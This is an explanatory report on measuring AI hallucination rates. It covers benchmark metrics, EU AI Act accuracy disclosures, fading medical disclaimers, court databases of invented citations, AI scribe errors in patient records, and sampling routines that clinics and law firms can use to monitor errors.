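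The third version is the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that takes marks off for wrong answers. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. This is worth measuring, but a model that gives fewer wrong answers can have a higher rate. Suppose one model gets 80 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, while another gets 40 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 42. The first model's hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and the second's is 18 ÷ 60, or 30%.

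According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5, for example, came first on the benchmark's overall index and on factual recall, but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations. A vendor using Fable 5 could truthfully advertise the first place, and its competitor the 15th.

Anthropic gives a more useful description of Claude Mythos 5.1. Without search tools, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. That may be an improvement for brainstorming but probably isn't for working out a drug dose. A hospital can judge this for itself because Anthropic reports the increase in both right and wrong answers.

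### Declaring accuracy under European law

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that will require some developers to state how accurate their systems are. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must declare its accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and lets the provider choose the metric, so a firm could declare a rate per sentence without giving one for whole documents.

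The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A hospital or court buying software in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on the Act for an accuracy figure.

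Even then, the duty will not apply to much of the software in this field. The list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but not the same tool when a law firm uses it. It also covers systems that prioritise emergency patients. A medical device counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, and an AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device. Buyers of products the duty does not cover will have to ask for the figures and write them into the contract.

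### The vanishing disclaimer

Members of the public don't read contracts or system cards. For years, the main warning they saw was a sentence in the answer, such as "I am not a doctor". *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often such disclaimers appeared when successive models were given 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. For questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 models to under 1% in 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

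The best defence of using fewer disclaimers is that newer models are more accurate. A disclaimer that appears on right and wrong answers alike also doesn't help readers tell them apart, and people learn to skip it. Still, it told first-time users that the answer had not come from a clinician, and nothing equally visible has replaced it. The decline doesn't by itself show that patients have been harmed, because the researchers measured the models' answers, not what people did with them.

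Expressing doubt about a particular answer is more useful than a blanket warning. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right overall. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. The first-person phrases reduced overreliance, but some people still followed wrong answers.

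The wording also has to match the model's uncertainty. Hedging every answer is no more useful than a general disclaimer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated its accuracy, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without improving the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to believe.

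Stating an overall accuracy rate has a more limited effect. In experiments that Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach published in 2019, people trusted a prediction program more when they were told it was more accurate, but the effect shrank once they had seen how well it did. That is reassuring when people can see the errors, but a patient who gets a wrong answer about a drug may never find out, and so will go on trusting the advertised figure. The traffic-light trial described earlier gave physicians both an accuracy figure and a signal for each case, so its benefit can't be credited to the figure.

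### Is one number better than none?

Some researchers and vendors have good reasons for preferring not to publish a headline rate. Fable 5 ranked first or 15th depending on the measure. People also apply a rate to tasks that nobody tested, as readers of The Next Web might have done. And a single figure gives developers an incentive to improve it, for instance by making the model decline more often or write shorter answers, whether or not that helps anyone.

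When a company withholds its error rate, people judge its answers by how fluent and thorough they look, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this makes them too trusting. Withholding error rates also benefits the least careful vendors. A company that admits to 22 flawed notes in 100 will lose sales to one that advertises its product as "hallucination-free", unless buyers demand the same information from both.

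The second argument is stronger for a product with a defined job, such as a scribe or a citation checker, because the maker knows the task and can publish one main rate alongside the other items from the template. The objection to a single number mostly succeeds for a general chatbot, because no one rate can cover questions about both birthdays and drug doses. Its developer could instead publish separate rates for a few common uses, including medical and legal questions, measured on a random sample of conversations rather than only those that went wrong.

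Drug makers already follow similar rules. European patient leaflets sort side effects by frequency, and "common" means that they affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people. When Dianne Berry and colleagues tested the words without the numbers, people took "common" to mean far more frequent than that, so leaflets now usually print the numbers as well. Companies have these numbers because they must run trials before they can sell a drug. If the maker of an AI scribe has checked only 200 notes, it can still fill in every line of the template, but its confidence intervals will be wide. A hospital that needs narrower ones will have to ask for more testing or do it itself.

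## Tracking errors in courts and clinics

A test on 200 notes cannot tell a hospital how a scribe will do over the following year. Once the software is in use, people mostly learn about its errors from incidents, such as a judge's complaint about an invented case or a patient's complaint about a letter. Counts of incidents make news, but they are a poor measure of reliability, because

reported incidents = documents written with AI × share with an error × share of those errors that somebody notices and reports

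If lawyers file 100,000 AI-drafted documents, 100 incidents could mean that one document in 1,000 contains an error and judges notice every one. They could also mean that one in 100 contains an error and judges notice a tenth of them. Some of the incidents may not involve AI.

### The court database

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who began listing court decisions about hallucinations in April 2025. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from judgments. His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls this a judgment call. Each case is one entry, however many errors it involves. The entry for *Mata*, for example, records ten invented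 authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

By 23 November 2026 the list had 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen:

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
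| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He does not consider hallucinations a serious problem for the courts, and told Robert that the number of cases is fairly small. His view is easier to believe because he has built a citation checker and would benefit if lawyers worried more.

### Is the fall real?

At least part of the fall comes from delays in adding cases. The four figures in the table add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reported only 719 cases in the whole database in January. Charlotin must have added about 225 older decisions since then, nearly a quarter of the pre-2026 total. If the third quarter of 2026 is equally incomplete, its true figure is about 490, more than the 462 now listed for the first quarter. The first quarter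 may grow too, though probably by less.

Decisions have continued to reach the list late this autumn. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases on Charlotin's list on 10 October. Charlotin added 150 over the next six weeks. The list has only 117 decisions from October and November, so at least 33 of the added cases must have been decided before October. The sharp drop in the last row of the table is therefore the least reliable part of the trend.

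Courts also take time to rule. A September decision may concern a brief drafted in the spring, so the newest models can explain little of the decline so far. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may be dealing with some false citations without writing about them.

In June 2026 Liu and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion than Charlotin. They found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations and described steady growth. However, their chart combines Charlotin's data with their own, ends before the third quarter, and shows a running total, which can never fall. Their ChatGPT experiment challenges his explanation more strongly, because the default models did not improve steadily between 2024 and late 2025. Growth has probably stopped since February, when the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's completed third-quarter data will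 make it clearer whether the number of cases is now falling.

Counts also differ according to who is looking. Lexis and Westlaw put a warning on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations, and the UNC Law Library compared their totals with Charlotin's American cases in early June:

| Source | Federal courts | State courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
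| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources have similar numbers of federal cases, but Charlotin has more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. All three miss any false citation that no judge wrote about.

### Errors that are harder to notice

The mix of errors may also be changing. In November, *Texas Lawyer* reported that fake citations were falling and that subtler errors might be taking their place. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on briefs written by AI. The strongest models cited real cases, but even they sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

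Courts catch some of these errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

A shift towards subtler errors would lower the count of reported errors even if the total number stayed the same. Suppose judges notice half of all invented cases but only a tenth of misstatements. Out of 1,000 invented cases, they would report 500. If half of those 1,000 errors became misstatements, they would report 250 invented cases and 50 misstatements, a fall of 40% with no improvement in accuracy. There is little evidence that this has happened. Harvey's results show that current models make subtle errors,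 but they don't show that such errors have become more common.

### The missing denominator

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented hallucination cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. The rate is a poor measure of the risk in a brief drafted with a chatbot, because most of the 40 million cases, especially the early ones, cannot have involved AI, and many never needed a brief.

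A better denominator would be the number of filings written with AI, which is hard to establish. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* adds that this figure excludes debt collection cases. The researchers also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate by comparing new complaints with filings from before ChatGPT and filings from Charlotin's list.

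If use is growing this fast, a flat or falling count of incidents supports Charlotin's view that tools have improved. But a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, usually cites few cases, so the number of AI-drafted complaints is only a rough guide to the number of AI-written citations.

Science has a better count because researchers can check published references in bulk. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Nobody can easily repeat this audit for American courts because, although federal filings are in one system, Hicks notes that state courts receive the vast majority of cases.

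### The British trackers

In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases involving AI hallucinations and expected better technology to solve the problem. By late October 2026 he had listed 100, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026). He provisionally classifies 64% as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, more than any other court or tribunal. Lee warns that the list mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed errors, and that it can't be used to tell whether lawyers or people representing themselves make more mistakes.

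The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales Court Cases* (2026) summarises the examples. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented. In another, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement. The second case is serious but doesn't involve a false citation, so the Bureau's 25 and Lee's 100 measure different things.

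### The crown prosecutor's invented case

In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Ravinder Dhillon, a senior crown prosecutor, had cited a case that does not exist while representing the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in a High Court dispute. The CPS brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. Bot Mutiny reports that the invented case had contributed to a decision to prosecute a child. Two senior judges called Dhillon's explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory".

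The *Guardian* understands that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). If so, a rule against using chatbots might not have prevented the error, because search engines now put AI answers above their ordinary results. The error came to light in the High Court, but few decisions to prosecute get that far, and a false authority in one that doesn't would probably go unnoticed. Lee made the case his 101st entry and said that the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", since many lower courts never publish their decisions.

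The CPS had already dealt with two other non-existent authorities that year, in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures reports that they first appeared in a CPS document in 2025 and that junior counsel repeated them in a second. Nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. Junior counsel later questioned the citations internally, shortly before the other side did. According to the Law Gazette, the CPS accepted in a letter of 3 March 2026 that they were inaccurate.

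Senior managers then reviewed 78 cases that the same lawyer had handled. A review like this covers a known number of cases, so it can produce an error rate, and it can find errors that no opponent or judge has noticed.

### When nobody knows whether AI was responsible

On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got there, but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline. It did not decide where the citations came from, because she had the same duty to check them whether or not AI had produced them.

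The company Axis Intelligence listed *State v. Smith* among 48 documented AI incidents. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that the company's own rules exclude judgments that do not establish the source of a false citation. In its entry, the company accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved.

The denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, and an invented case with no other explanation is now good reason to suspect a chatbot. But invented citations existed before chatbots, and Liu and colleagues mention one that a federal court in Puerto Rico discussed in 2009. Even when AI is the likely cause, courts rarely learn which product made the error. Vaquill AI counted 587 entries involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database, and 466 of them listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so the database is nearly useless for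 comparing products.

### What patients find in their records

In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Stanciuc reports that the health service in England uses 27 different scribes and that no national body oversees them. Besides the "null demyelination" error described earlier, one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A second left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. A third recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

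Patients were often the ones who noticed these errors, which is worrying because a patient can recognise a drug they have never taken but may not know that a test result is missing. The warning shows that these errors reach patients' records, but not how often.

Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia who agreed to let a urologist use an AI scribe at her first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read the specialist's letter to her family doctor. It said she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use would affect her case.

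The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not work out how the reference to mushrooms had got into it. She thought the error came from dictation or transcription. As in *State v. Smith*, the origin of the false statement is uncertain.

### Why medicine has no such database

Charlotin can build his list because opposing parties have a reason to look up citations, and judges may describe the errors in public. A medical note has no opposing party to check it. It is confidential, and the next doctor to read it usually trusts it. If a false entry leads to the wrong treatment months later, the patient and the doctor may both attribute the harm to the illness.

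Hospitals have systems for reporting incidents, but staff report only a small part of what goes wrong. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues looked for harm caused by medical care in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Using several methods, they found 393 cases. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four of them.

Courts can miss just as much when nobody opposes a claim. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had ruled for the creditor by default. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. These were ordinary paperwork and review errors, not AI errors, and they came to light only because someone checked a sample.

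### A monitoring routine

A clinic can do the same with its scribe. The clinic knows how many notes the software has written, so it has the denominator that the court trackers lack. It can also look for errors instead of waiting for complaints.

Before launch, two clinicians compare a few hundred drafts with the recordings to establish a starting error rate. After launch, the clinic draws a random sample of notes every month. The sample must come from all the notes, not just the ones doctors complain about, because those contain errors the doctors have already noticed. With the patients' permission, the clinic has to keep the recordings and unedited drafts until the review is finished. A recording often can't confirm examination findings, so somebody should ask the doctor about them the same day.

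Reviewers should grade both the draft and the signed note, using the same definitions and severity grades as before launch, and preferably without knowing which version of the software wrote the draft. If 22 of 100 drafts contain an unsupported statement and 11 of the signed notes still do, doctors are catching half of these errors. A fall in that share is a warning even if the drafts stay the same. Edits are easier to count but are a bad substitute, because doctors edit less both when the drafts improve and when they stop reading them.

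The clinic should set the level that triggers suspension in advance, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad month. The imaginary scribe from the previous section made a serious unsupported statement in 3% of its drafts. The table shows how two monthly samples would perform with a trigger that gives a false alarm in about one month in 100.

| Notes checked per month | Suspend at this many serious errors | Chance of noticing a rise to 6% that month | Chance of noticing a rise to 12% that month |
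|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 25% | 92% |
| 400 | 21 | about 76% | over 99% |

A clinic that checks 100 notes a month would probably miss a doubling of serious errors in any one month. Checking 400 is much better, but it takes 100 hours at 15 minutes per note. A small clinic could instead combine four months of results to reach 400 notes, though it would respond to problems more slowly.

A clinic should not rely on statistics alone to decide when to suspend the AI tool. If it has calculated that it can tolerate a 5% error rate, a rise from 3% to 4% calls for an investigation, not suspension. Some errors should trigger suspension whatever the overall rate, such as a false allergy that reaches a patient's record through the same fault twice. Suspension has risks too, because doctors who go back to typing also make mistakes, so the clinic needs to know roughly how many.

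Software updates need a separate check. The clinic can keep a fixed set of recordings, run every new version on them before switching, and compare the drafts with the old ones. The set should include appointments that involve rare drugs, children or an interpreter, because a random sample may contain very few of them. The clinic still needs the monthly sample, because patients change and doctors start using the scribe for things that nobody tested.

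A law firm can follow the same routine with citations. Checking five filed briefs a month, with 30 citations each, takes about 12 hours at five minutes per citation. The reviewer has to open each case, confirm that it supports the point and make sure it is still good law. Free Law Project, the charity that runs CourtListener, offers a free lookup tool, but Hicks says it only checks whether a case exists. A firm that relied on it alone could record fewer errors every month while its briefs misstated more cases.

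A firm that finds even one invented case in a brief it has filed should have to tell the court, stop using the tool for research, and check earlier filings by the same people, as the CPS did with its 78 cases.
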